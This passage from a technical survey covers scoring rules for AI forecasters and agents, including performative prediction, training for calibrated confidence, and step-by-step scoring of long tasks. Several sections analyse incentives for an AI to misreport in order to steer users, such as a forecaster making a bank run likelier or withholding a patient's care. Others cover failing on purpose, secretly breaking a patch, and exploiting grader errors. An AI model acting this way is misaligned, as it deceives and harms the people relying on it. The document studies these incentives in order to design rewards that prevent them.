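| 0.7 | 0.55 | −0.0225 | −0.2475 | −0.27 |
| 1 | 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.30 |

A report of 0 scores best in expectation, even though the release then has a 20% chance of being ready. Compared with the honest report, it loses 0.04 points for inaccuracy but gains 0.08 because the outcome is more predictable. It also halves the chance that the release will be ready.

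The agent has an incentive to tell even tiny lies. If it lowers its report from 0.4 to 0.39, it gains about 0.001 from predictability and loses only 0.000025 from inaccuracy. The gain is roughly proportional to the size of the misstatement, while the loss grows with its square, as it does for any strictly proper score.

### How inaccurate the best report can be

Changing to another strictly proper score doesn't solve the problem in general. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any such score and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, reports can influence the event in a way that makes that probability the only accurate report but gives a different report a higher expected score. This holds even if changing the report always changes the event's probability by a smaller amount.

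These cases are also typical. Let f(r) be the chance of the event after report r. By the formula from the first section, the expected score is G(r) + (f(r) − r)G′(r). At the best report, unless it is 0 or 1, the slope of this expression is zero, which gives

r − f(r) = f′(r)G′(r)/G″(r).

The left side is the error in the report. It is zero only if a small change in the report has no effect on the event, or if G is flat at that point. For the Brier score, G is flat only at one half. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth and varied family, the best report has probability zero of being a fixed point between 0 and 1.

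The same equation also gives a bound on the error. For the Brier score, G′/G″ equals r − ½, so the error is at most half the steepest slope of f. If raising the report by 0.1 never moves the chance by more than 0.01, the slope is at most 0.1 and the best report is off by at most 0.05. If the slope stays below some L < 1, there is only one fixed point, and the best report is within L/(2 − 2L) of it.

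Oesterheld and colleagues found in simulations that the worst cases reach these limits for slopes up to 0.5. They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, with 948 randomly generated patterns of influence. The straight-line distance between the best report and the probabilities it produced averaged 0.10. The location of the fixed point affected the error more than the strength of the influence did.

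If there are several fixed points, the scoring rule also gives the forecaster preferences among them. In one of the paper's examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Reports of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all fixed points. Under the Brier score, an honest 0.1 and an honest 0.9 both have an expected score of −0.09, so the forecaster does equally well whether the bank is probably safe or probably ruined. Under the paper's formula for how readers react, the highest-scoring report is 1, which raises the chance of a run to about 95% and has an expected score of about −0.05.

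### A steeper score for yes-or-no events

For events with two outcomes, the user can make the error as small as they like by choosing G so that G′/G″ is small everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues use G(r) = e^(Kr), for which G′/G″ is 1/K, so the error is at most 1/K times the steepest slope of f. In the release example, the agent reports 0.5 when K = 10, and the resulting chance is 0.45. When K = 50, it reports 0.42 and the resulting chance is 0.41.

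But this score creates a very uneven incentive. With K = 10, the penalty for a very small misstatement is about 150 times as large when the chance is 0.75 as when it is 0.25. With K = 50, it is about 72 billion times as large. A system trained on such a score would learn to forecast well near 0.75 but learn almost nothing near 0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with this kind of guarantee has the same defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

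To choose K, the user must know an upper limit on how strongly the forecast affects the event. The user should also know which outcome they prefer, because this score favours the highest fixed point. For the bank, the mirror-image curve e^(K(1 − r)) would be better because it favours the lowest.

The repair fails for three or more outcomes, such as a release that may be on time, late or cancelled. A forecast with two outcomes can move only up or down a line, and the score can get steeper all the way along it. The possible forecasts for three outcomes fill a triangle, and no score can be steep enough in every direction at once. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, some error remains whatever the score. When the forecast influences the event only weakly, the smallest limit on the error that a user can guarantee is roughly proportional to the strength of that influence.

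### Training that ignores the forecast's influence

All these results assume a forecaster that accounts for its own influence when it chooses a report. If the forecaster instead treats the current chance of the event as given and picks the best report for that chance, its choice is stable only if the report produces the same chance. Under a strictly proper score, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points.

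Repeated retraining is one way to find them. The developer publishes a forecast, measures how often the event happens, and trains the model to give that frequency as its next forecast. If the first forecast for the release is 0, the next ones are 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, and they converge on 0.4. This works if the slope of f stays between −1 and 1.

Ordinary gradient training has a similar effect. After each outcome, the developer moves the report in the direction that would have improved its score for that outcome. Under the Brier score, the average change is proportional to f(r) − r, which is zero only at a fixed point. In *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson call this a "stop-gradient" because the calculation leaves out the report's effect on the outcome.

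Other training methods bring that effect back. Policy gradient methods try different reports and make the higher-scoring ones more likely. In the release example the expected score is −0.2 − 0.1r, so these methods push the report steadily down to 0. Treutlein and Hudson point out that Q-learning, which estimates the total score of each possible report, has the same result. A search over training settings that keeps the highest-scoring one can also have this result, even if each training run uses a stop-gradient. The developer therefore has to control how it selects models as well as how it trains them.

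A system trained only on past events gets no reward for influencing them. But in *Joint Scoring Rules*, Rubi Hudson warns that a model that has learned to search for high-scoring predictions may start to exploit its influence once it is deployed and can affect the events it predicts.

A market of small forecasters also comes close to a fixed point. Suppose the manager reads the average of 100 equally weighted forecasts. Each forecaster moves the release's chance by only a hundredth as much as before, so it gains far more from accuracy than from influence. By Treutlein and Hudson's formula, each would report about 0.399. This works only if the user keeps any one forecaster, or group acting together, from having much weight.

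None of these methods picks a good fixed point. If a developer repeatedly retrains the newspaper's AI, its forecast ends at 0.1 if it started below 0.6 and at 0.9 if it started above. Treutlein and Hudson still consider this safer than letting the system choose the fixed point that scores best. It is safest when the user can establish that there is only one fixed point and that this point is acceptable.

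### Fining forecasters who misreport

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) considers a user who can audit the forecaster and impose a fine. The forecaster is more likely to fail the audit the further its forecast is from p, the chance the event would have had without the forecast.

The release example fits one of Chan's two models if p is 0.4, since the forecast then moves the chance halfway from p to the report r. Suppose the expected fine is k times the squared gap between r and p. For k of at least 0.125, the agent's best report under the Brier score is 0.4 − 0.05/k, which is 0.35 if k is 1 and 0.395 if k is 10. A larger fine brings the report closer to 0.4, but no finite fine makes it exactly 0.4, because the expected fine for a small enough lie is less than the gain from influence. Chan proves the same for every strictly proper score in both models, unless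 p is 0, 0.5 or 1.

The solution is to replace the score with a fixed fee and keep the audit. Then only the fine depends on the report, so the forecaster does best by reporting p.

But the audit requires the user to find out how far the report is from p, and a user who could do that would hardly need the forecast. Chan acknowledges this and adds that it is unclear how to fine an AI system. A developer could subtract the fine from the reward in training, but would still need an independent estimate of p.

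The rule also doesn't always produce a forecast that is accurate once people hear it. In Chan's other model, a confident forecast pulls the chance towards one half, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. If p is 0.9, a report of 0.9 lowers the chance to about 0.64. The report still passes the audit because it matches the chance the event would have had if nobody had heard the forecast.

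### Forecasting the outcome of each response

Sometimes no report is accurate. Hudson describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Any report above 70% lowers the chance to 20%, and any other report leaves it at 90%, so there is no fixed point. Gradient training would send the forecast back and forth across the threshold. A forecaster that maximises its Brier score reports exactly 70%, the closest it can get to 90% without triggering the care that would probably save the patient.

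One solution is to ask only about events that people have no time to change. Boeken and colleagues mention a study of Covid-19 forecasts for Germany and Poland that looked only a short time ahead for this reason. Another is to ask for two numbers, the chance of death with extra care and the chance without it. The correct answers are 0.2 and 0.9 whatever the hospital does. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly forecasts temperatures for several emission scenarios.

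Boeken and colleagues prove that, if the user knows only which variables can influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the forecast can affect the outcome only through the variable in the condition. Conditioning on whether a patient gets extra care fails this test if a grim forecast also makes nurses check on the patient less often. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for a forecast for each restaurant but not for each dish. A forecast that the diner won't enjoy a restaurant can lead them to order something cheap there, which makes the forecast come true. The user must therefore know every way the forecast can affect the outcome and describe the possible responses in enough detail to cover them all.

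Conditional forecasts also make training easier. Boeken and colleagues show that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, a single round of retraining reaches the correct pair of numbers if the hospital sometimes gives extra care and sometimes doesn't, whatever the forecast.

An ordinary score still doesn't reward the correct forecast because, as in the previous section, the forecaster can steer the hospital by lying about the action the hospital won't take. The honest pair of forecasts has an expected Brier score of −0.16. If the forecaster instead reports 0.95 with extra care and 0.9 without, the hospital withholds the care and the expected score rises to −0.09.

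If the user doesn't control how people respond to the forecast, the forecaster may also lie about the event's chance under the action people do take. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives an example in which an event has a 0.5 chance under one action and a 0.25 chance under another. People take the first action if the forecast is close to correct, so an honest forecaster scores −0.25. If it reports 0.4 for both actions, people take the second, and it gets a higher score of −0.21 even though the event's true chance under that action is 0.25.

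Boeken and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem for scores that depend only on the outcome and the report for the action taken, provided that some events are easier to score well on than others. For any such score, people could respond to the forecast in a way that gives a false report about the observed action a higher expected score than the truth, even if every action always has some chance of happening. Dividing the score by the probability of the action, as in the previous section, avoids this problem, but the user must know the probabilities and keep them all above zero.

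### Adding a small score to the user's own payoff

Boeken and colleagues offer two other solutions. The first is for a user who always takes the action that looks best. The forecaster receives the user's payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1, plus a strictly proper score between 0 and some Δ. The user sets Δ below the smallest difference in expected payoff between any two actions, so no gain in the score can make up for the payoff lost by steering the user to a worse action.

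In the hospital example, let survival be worth 1 and death 0. The expected payoff is 0.8 with extra care and 0.1 without it, a difference of 0.7, so Δ can be 0.5. If we add 1 to the Brier score before multiplying by Δ, an honest forecaster's expected total is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 1.22. A forecaster that persuades the hospital not to give extra care can expect at most 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.91, or about 0.56.

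The user must be able to assign a number to every outcome and know a lower limit on the difference in value between actions. The user then gets an exact forecast for the chosen action, even with many possible outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer's result in the previous section, that a principal can strictly elicit only the expected utility, doesn't apply here because they allowed actions to be arbitrarily close in value. If two actions might differ by only 0.001, Δ must be smaller still, and the forecaster has almost no incentive to be precise.

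### Removing the reward for predictability

The second solution is to pay only for accuracy. The forecaster's interest in influence comes from the unpredictability term, −f(1 − f), where f is the chance that the report produces. The user can't see f, but it can cancel that term on average by observing two independent outcomes under the same forecast and the same action. If the outcomes are x₁ and x₂, the score

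−(x₁ − r)(x₂ − r)

has an expected value of exactly −(r − f)². This is the simplest case of a formula that Boeken and colleagues give for any number of outcomes from two upwards. In the release example, a report of 0 now earns −0.04 on average and the honest 0.4 earns 0, so the honest report is best. The forecaster is also indifferent among fixed points, so the newspaper's AI would no longer gain by announcing a bank run.

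This method doesn't require the user to know how the forecast affects the event, but it does require repeated outcomes. A hospital has these because one forecast can cover many similar patients, while a manager with a single release has only one outcome.

Even in the hospital example, this score doesn't penalize a forecaster for steering the hospital away from extra care. A forecaster that reports 0.9 without extra care and 0.95 with it earns 0, because the hospital withholds the care and the first number is accurate. An honest forecaster also earns 0, so the score only removes the incentive to steer the hospital.

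### Making forecasters compete

Hudson removes the same term by using a second forecaster. Two forecasters with the same information each report a chance for every action, and each receives its own Brier score minus the other's. If the chosen action gives the event a chance p, the first forecaster expects

(r₂ − p)² − (r₁ − p)².

Both scores contain the term −p(1 − p), which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A forecaster that makes the world more predictable therefore raises its rival's score as much as its own. One outcome is enough to score them both.

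The user must also combine the forecasts suitably. In Hudson's main version, the user takes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each action, then chooses the action that looks best. Suppose both hospital forecasters say 0.95 with extra care and 0.9 without. The hospital withholds the care, and both earn 0. If one of them changes its 0.95 to the true value, 0.2, the hospital gives the care and that forecaster expects to earn 0.75², or about 0.56, at its rival's expense, so the shared lie is unstable. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the user takes the action it would choose if it knew the truth, and both forecasters are honest about that action. Averaging the two forecasts also works if the user has ordinary expected-utility preferences.

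The user doesn't need to build their preferences into the score, try bad actions or observe repeated outcomes. Hudson also proves that among scores that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum scores of this form give the guarantee, so a developer is unlikely to get the guarantee by accident.

Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A simulated user favoured actions with high expected utility, and the training deliberately let each model learn from its influence on the user's choice. Models trained without competition became the most accurate about the actions the user chose, because they steered the user towards predictable ones. Their forecasts across all actions improved early on but then got worse, and the user's utility stopped rising. With competition, accuracy across all actions and the user's utility both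 kept improving.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. One form of competition was between two slightly different forecasts from the same model, made by randomly switching off parts of the network. This competition reduced the steering faster and further than removing the reward for it.

The proofs assume that the forecasters know the same things. If the second forecaster knows nothing and always reports 0.5, its Brier score is −0.25 whatever happens. Subtracting this constant leaves the first forecaster with the ordinary Brier score and its usual preference for predictable actions. Using two forecasts from one model makes a large difference in knowledge less likely, and the simulations suggest that small differences do little harm. Hudson leaves the theory for forecasters with different information to future work.

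A more serious objection applies to forecasters that can also act. Suppose two coding agents both believe that a patch has a 0.9 chance of working, and one of them can secretly break it. Under an ordinary Brier score, that agent improves its expected score by 0.09 if it breaks the patch and reports 0. Under competition, its expected gain from doing so is 0.81, nine times as large, because its rival still reports 0.9. Competition removes the benefit of influencing the outcome only when the influence affects both forecasters' scores equally. The user therefore needs to ensure that the forecasters can affect the outcome only through their forecasts, which rules out an agent that forecasts the success of its own work.

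## Rewarding an agent for succeeding and for stating its chance of success

Competition between forecasters doesn't help with a coding agent that forecasts whether its own patch will work, because the agent also writes the patch. The developer has to train it both to write a patch that works and to state the chance that it will. We assume for now that the agent will act regardless of the chance it reports, so it can't gain permission to act by changing its report.

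Suppose the agent could write either of two patches, one with a 70% chance of working and one with a 2% chance. If its only reward is the Brier score, an honest report scores −0.21 on average for the first patch and −0.02 for the second, so the agent writes the patch that will almost certainly fail and honestly reports 0.02. It can get a perfect score by submitting an empty file and reporting 0. The agent can therefore fail on purpose without lying, whereas it had to lie to get the worse patch deployed when an operator chose between patches.

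### How much weight the Brier score can have

The remedy is to add one point for success. Let k be the weight on the Brier score. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so honesty is still the best policy, and an honest report earns

p − kp(1 − p) = (1 − k)p + kp².

The slope of this payoff is 1 − k + 2kp. The slope is lowest at p = 0, where it equals 1 − k, so the payoff rises with p over the whole range from 0 to 1 only if k is at most 1. If k is 1, the payoff is p², the same as for the bonus that led the agent to recommend the better of two patches.

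| Chance of success | Brier score alone | Success + Brier score | Success + 2 × Brier score | Success + log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.0004 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the log score, the slope of the expected payoff is 1 + log(p/(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. The agent therefore prefers a patch with a 0.02 chance of success to one with a 0.25 chance. A larger bonus for success shrinks this range but never removes it. With a bonus of five points, the expected payoff still falls until p reaches about 0.007.

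The agent gains by failing over a wider range than these slopes suggest, because it can nearly always find an action that is certain to fail. That action earns 0, so a real attempt is worthwhile only if it earns more than 0 on average. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that the attempt's chance of success must be above 0.5 if k is 2, and above about 0.65 with the log score.

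Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prove the general condition that success must earn at least as much as failure at every honest report. A tiny change to an honest report makes no difference to the expected reward, so as the chance of success rises, the expected reward changes at a rate equal to the reward for success minus the reward for failure. Under a proper score this gap never shrinks as the report rises, so, as Tan and colleagues show, the developer only needs to check reports near 0. As the report approaches 0, the weighted Brier score's reward approaches 1 − k for a success and 0 for a failure, while the log score's reward for a success falls to minus infinity.

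*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that the combined reward with k = 1 equals twice the profit of a user who acts when the report exceeds a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. This is the random-cost scheme from the section on profit. Tan and colleagues prove that any other weighting of the thresholds also gives a safe reward. Conversely, they prove that every safe reward is such a weighted mixture of profits plus a constant for each outcome, where the constant for success is at least as large as the constant for failure.

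### Models that fail on purpose

Training a language model with the Brier score alone can teach it to fail. Damani and colleagues did this to a model they had already trained to answer questions correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero. The model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its calibration was perfect.

A combined reward with the wrong weight does subtler damage. Tan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed two randomly chosen source paragraphs from each question, which made some questions much harder. The table gives the model's accuracy after training.

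| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Success + Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Success + 2 × Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Success + log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

When the Brier score had double weight, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. This matches the theory, in which failing on purpose increases the reward only when the chance of success is low. A model trained for correctness got between 39% and 53% of a set of difficult mathematics problems right, but both faulty rewards reduced accuracy on them to almost zero.

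But a faulty reward doesn't always make a model fail on purpose. On another mathematics set, the model with double Brier weight got 31.9% of hard problems right, against 32.3% with correctness-only training, although failing most of those problems on purpose should have earned more reward. Damani and colleagues found the same inconsistency with the log score. In a small task they built, a model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options, then predicts the next draw or answers −1 to decline. The model trained with the log score declined nearly every time and had zero accuracy, while the one trained with the Brier score got 34.4% right. Yet on HotpotQA the log-score model got 59.5% right, compared with 62.1% for the Brier model, and showed no sign of failing on purpose. Tan and colleagues leave open what determines whether a model learns to do so. A developer who tests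 a faulty reward on one set of tasks may therefore see nothing wrong, and calibration figures won't reveal the problem, because deliberate failures improve them.

### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues ran the main test of the combined reward with k = 1. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B, reasons about a question, gives an answer, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence. The training method, GRPO, samples a group of 32 responses to each question and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. Damani and colleagues trained one model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each missing up to two of the relevant paragraphs, and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. They then tested both on kinds of questions that the models had not trained on.

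Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, after sorting answers into ten bands of confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on new tasks | Calibration error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: success + Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
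| Mathematics: before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: success + Brier score | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The combined reward lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on the tasks used for training and greatly improved calibration. Training on correctness alone made calibration on new tasks worse than before any training. Results for two other models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, were similar, though Qwen3-8B's calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

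Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, and its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The combined-reward model's error rose from 0.03 to 0.09 when they told it to skip this analysis.

A developer can also prevent deliberate failure by not applying the Brier score to the answer. Damani and colleagues first trained a model for correctness, then applied the Brier score only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0% and calibration error was 0.08, so the model's confidence roughly matched how often it was right overall. But its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence only 53% of the time, compared with 69% under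 the combined reward. A separate classifier, the critic described in the section on approval, reached 66%. On mathematics, the classifier scored 78% and the combined-reward model 67%, but using the classifier means training and running a second large model.

Later results differ on whether the combined reward lowers accuracy. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found no drop. Averaged over eight sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B got 65.3% right with the combined reward and 64.2% with a reward for correctness only. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports a noticeable drop on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition and attributes it to interference between the two goals.

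The payoff, p², could also explain a loss on very hard problems because it is almost flat near zero. Raising the chance of success from 0.02 to 0.04 gains the agent only 0.0012 points, compared with 0.02 under correctness-only training. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which trains agents that use tools, raises the related concern that with k = 1, a correct answer with a confidence of 0 earns no more than a wrong one. The paper therefore tries a Brier weight of one third, which would increase the gain in the example above to about 0.014.

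### Actions that only gather evidence

A strictly proper score can give the agent a reason to take some actions, such as running tests, without a bonus for success. If the agent runs a test suite that leaves the patch unchanged, the results may raise or lower its belief that the patch works, but the possible new beliefs must average out to the old one, or the agent would already have changed its mind. The expected score for an honest report is a convex function of the agent's belief, so its average over the possible new beliefs is never below its value at the old belief, and more evidence cannot lower the expected score. For the Brier score, the expected gain is the variance of the new belief, which is why the test suite in the first section raised the agent's expected score by 0.0625 points.

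Unlike running tests, editing the patch changes its chance of success. An agent rewarded only by a Brier score can gain as much by breaking a patch as by perfecting it. With the combined reward, improving the patch from a 0.7 chance of success to 0.9 raises the expected reward from 0.49 to 0.81, and breaking it lowers the expected reward to 0. The incentive to run tests is the same as under the Brier score alone, so the combined reward suits an agent that both tests and edits.

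The two kinds of action aren't always easy to tell apart. A load test that may crash the server can change the outcome, and so can asking engineers whether they will finish by Friday. The bonus must also be for something the operator wants, so an agent that forecasts bank failures should not earn a point when a bank fails.

News forecasting is the clearest case in which an agent gathers evidence about an outcome it cannot influence. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent based on the open model GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The events were already over, so the agent could not affect them. For each event, it made forecasts as of several dates before the outcome was known. It could search a news archive, read articles and run calculations, and its reward was the Brier score plus small penalties for badly formatted output. The archive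 showed only articles published by the forecast date, because otherwise the agent could have learned to look up the answer.

On 230 later events, the outcome the agent rated most likely happened 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6% before training. Its average Brier score, here the negative sum of squared errors across all possible outcomes (from −2 to 0), improved from −0.731 to −0.626, and from −0.612 to −0.528 on a second benchmark, FutureX. After training, it was about as good as Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger general model, on the first benchmark and slightly worse on the second. It was still well behind the market, with an average log score 0.40 below that of the market's own probabilities, compared with 0.73 below before training.

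Ye and colleagues prove that a forecaster's expected shortfall has two parts. The first is the gap between the forecast that the whole archive would justify and the one justified by the articles the forecaster found. The second is the gap between the forecast those articles justify and the one it reports. To measure training's effect on each part, they saved the articles that the agent found before and after training and had different models forecast from each set. The later articles improved every model's score, by between 0.011 and 0.016. With the same articles, the trained agent scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. So training improved both the agent's search and its use of the evidence it found, with the larger gain in turning evidence into probabilities.

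A model that learns to forecast only from articles chosen for it may not learn to search. Ye and colleagues trained the same base model this way, using an earlier method called OpenForecaster. When they gave it the search tools, the trained model made fewer tool calls per forecast than the untrained one (8.3 versus 12.4) and had a slightly worse Brier score. Its output format, which gives a probability for only one outcome, may account for part of the difference in Brier scores.

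### Why training may stop short of honesty

The theorems describe the policy that maximizes reward, but training may never find it. Wang and colleagues found that, before any such training, three open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many answers were wrong. After training with the combined reward, Qwen3-8B still used only a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found the same clustering on programming tasks, where right and wrong answers shared the same few confidence values.

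This happens because the model learns only from the confidence values it tries. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for each value is proportional to how often the model states it. If a model gives 0.95 as its confidence in 99% of its responses, the total signal is at most 2% of the difference between the best and worst expected scores, however wrong 0.95 is.

They fix this with ordinary fine-tuning before applying the reward. They sample 50 answers to each question and assign each answer a confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 1 if the answer was right, or 0 if it was wrong. They then train the model on equal numbers of examples at each level of confidence. With this preparation, the combined reward reduced calibration error to 0.09 rather than 0.14 on mathematics, and to 0.18 rather than 0.31 on new tasks. Accuracy also rose slightly.

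Clustering does the most harm to users who act only on the most reliable answers. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, measured the largest share of mathematics questions for which a user could accept the model's answers while keeping the error rate below 5%. With the combined reward, that share was 0.8%. The measure is strict, because if many answers share the top confidence value and 6% of them are wrong, the user can accept none of them. They raised the share to 42.4% with a reward that compares each answer's confidence with thresholds calculated from many other answers.

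However, their reward doesn't elicit literal probabilities. For a fixed threshold, an agent that believes its answer is more likely right than wrong does best by reporting 1, as under the linear score in the first section. Additional rewards for varied values spread the reports out again. An operator can use these reports to rank answers, but can't take 0.8 to mean an 80% chance.

A safe reward can also be hard to learn from. Tan and colleagues tested one that gives an agent r for success and r + log(1 − r) for failure, where r is its stated chance of success. This reward penalizes false certainty as heavily as the log score does, without ever making failure attractive. On the difficult mathematics set, the model trained with it got 23% to 33% right, compared with 39% to 53% for correctness-only training. This may be because the reward for trying is small. An honest agent with a 0.4 chance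 of success expects only 0.09 points, compared with 0.16 under the combined reward.

Standard GRPO can distort the probabilities an agent learns to report, because it divides each reward's distance from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose an agent's reports for an event vary slightly around 0.9. Its Brier scores will vary about nine times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does, so the division gives non-events one ninth of their proper weight relative to events. If the true chance is 0.9, training then pushes the reports towards 0.99. Ye and colleagues derive this distortion in general and found it in practice. Their agent's average Brier score was −0.763 with the division and −0.673 without it, while the outcome it rated most likely was correct about equally often. Part of that difference came from a few more invalid answers with the division, but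 the gap was as large when they trained on the log score, where invalid answers were rare either way. Leaving out the division fixes the problem, and Damani and colleagues also left it out.

### When the grader is wrong

The agent learns to forecast whether the grader will accept its work, which may differ from whether the work is correct. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of working patches and 10% of broken ones. An agent that believes its patch has a 0.3 chance of working does best by reporting 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7, or about 0.36. The bonus for success also leads it to prefer patches that the grader is likely to accept by mistake. A calibration test that uses the same grader would not reveal either problem.

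Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA answers by exact match, so a correct answer in different words counted as a failure. They found that errors by the automatic math checker could make training unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers. Tan and colleagues list grading errors as a limitation of their work because such errors can bias the confidence a model learns to state.

Many uses have no reliable grader. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that the correct answer is usually unavailable when a model writes open-ended text, and suggests using agreement among several answers or several models instead. An agent would then learn to forecast agreement, including agreement on shared mistakes. The paper also proposes a penalty equal to the absolute gap between confidence and outcome, but this is another form of the linear score, so it rewards false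 certainty.

### After the scoring stops

A deployed agent usually receives no score, so its honesty depends on whether what it learned in training carries over to new tasks. Results on new tasks show that it partly does. The combined-reward model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA had a calibration error of 0.03 there and 0.21 elsewhere. On unfamiliar tasks, it could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers. Ye and colleagues' forecasting agent kept its advantage on later events, but the type of task and the tools were the same. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) reports that rewarding agents in a simulated household for both success and calibration reduced their calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering their success rate, but this was in the same simulation they had trained in.

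Testing on a single new task can be misleading about how well calibration carries over. The correctness-only model stated 85% to 100% confidence on almost everything, so it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions that it answered correctly about 90% of the time.

A model can also carry habits from training into subjects where they lower its accuracy. Damani and colleagues briefly fine-tuned one model before training it on mathematics with the combined reward. On other subjects, it often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Its accuracy on those subjects was 43.8%, the lowest of any model in that comparison, although its calibration was the best. Adding a prompt instruction not to put arbitrary numbers in the answer field raised accuracy to 49.8%.

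Later training can also undo the calibration. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* describes how training a model to agree with users damages its confidence estimates, and suggests adding a calibration penalty to the reward during that training. So a developer who trains for honest confidence and then for user approval would need to keep a proper score in the reward in both stages.

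## Scoring an agent's confidence at each step of a long task

A model that answers a question states its confidence once. A coding agent that moves a company's records to a new database may take thirty steps, and the operator wants to know early if the task is going wrong. The agent can state its confidence at every step, but all thirty reports have to be checked against the same outcome, which is whether the task succeeded.

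The operator first has to define what the number at each step means. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) defines the target at step t as p_t, the chance that the task will eventually succeed, given everything that has happened so far and the agent's policy (its way of choosing actions). A developer could estimate p_t by saving the run at step t, resuming it many times with the same agent, and counting the successes. The chance rises when the agent finds something useful and falls when it makes a mistake. As with the test results in the previous section, the possible new values average out to the old one. If the chance is 0.5 now and the next test is equally likely to raise it to 0.7 or lower it, the lower value must be 0.3.

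The chance that the whole task succeeds is different from the chance that the current step is correct. Hathidara points out that a long task usually has many valid routes, so it is often unclear what a correct step would be. Even when it is clear, accurate probabilities for the steps don't multiply into an accurate probability for the task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying gives 0.25. But if both steps succeed when the same coin toss lands heads, the true chance is 0.5. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, it is 0.

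### One proper score per step

Raghu and colleagues score every report against the final outcome and add up the results. Let r_t be the report at step t, x the outcome (1 or 0), and S any strictly proper score. The Trajectory Proper Score of a run with T steps is

w₁S(r₁, x) + w₂S(r₂, x) + … + w_T S(r_T, x),

where the evaluator fixes the weights in advance and all of them are positive.

At step t, given everything so far, the task will succeed with probability p_t. The agent's report r_t affects only one term of the sum, a strictly proper score for a yes-or-no event, so that term's expected value is highest when r_t = p_t. The same is true at every other step, so the expected total is highest only if every report is honest. This holds however the steps depend on each other, as long as the reports do not change what happens later in the run.

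The weights let the evaluator count some steps more than others. Raghu and colleagues mostly use weights that decrease linearly, because an early warning leaves more time to act. In a three-step run, these weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

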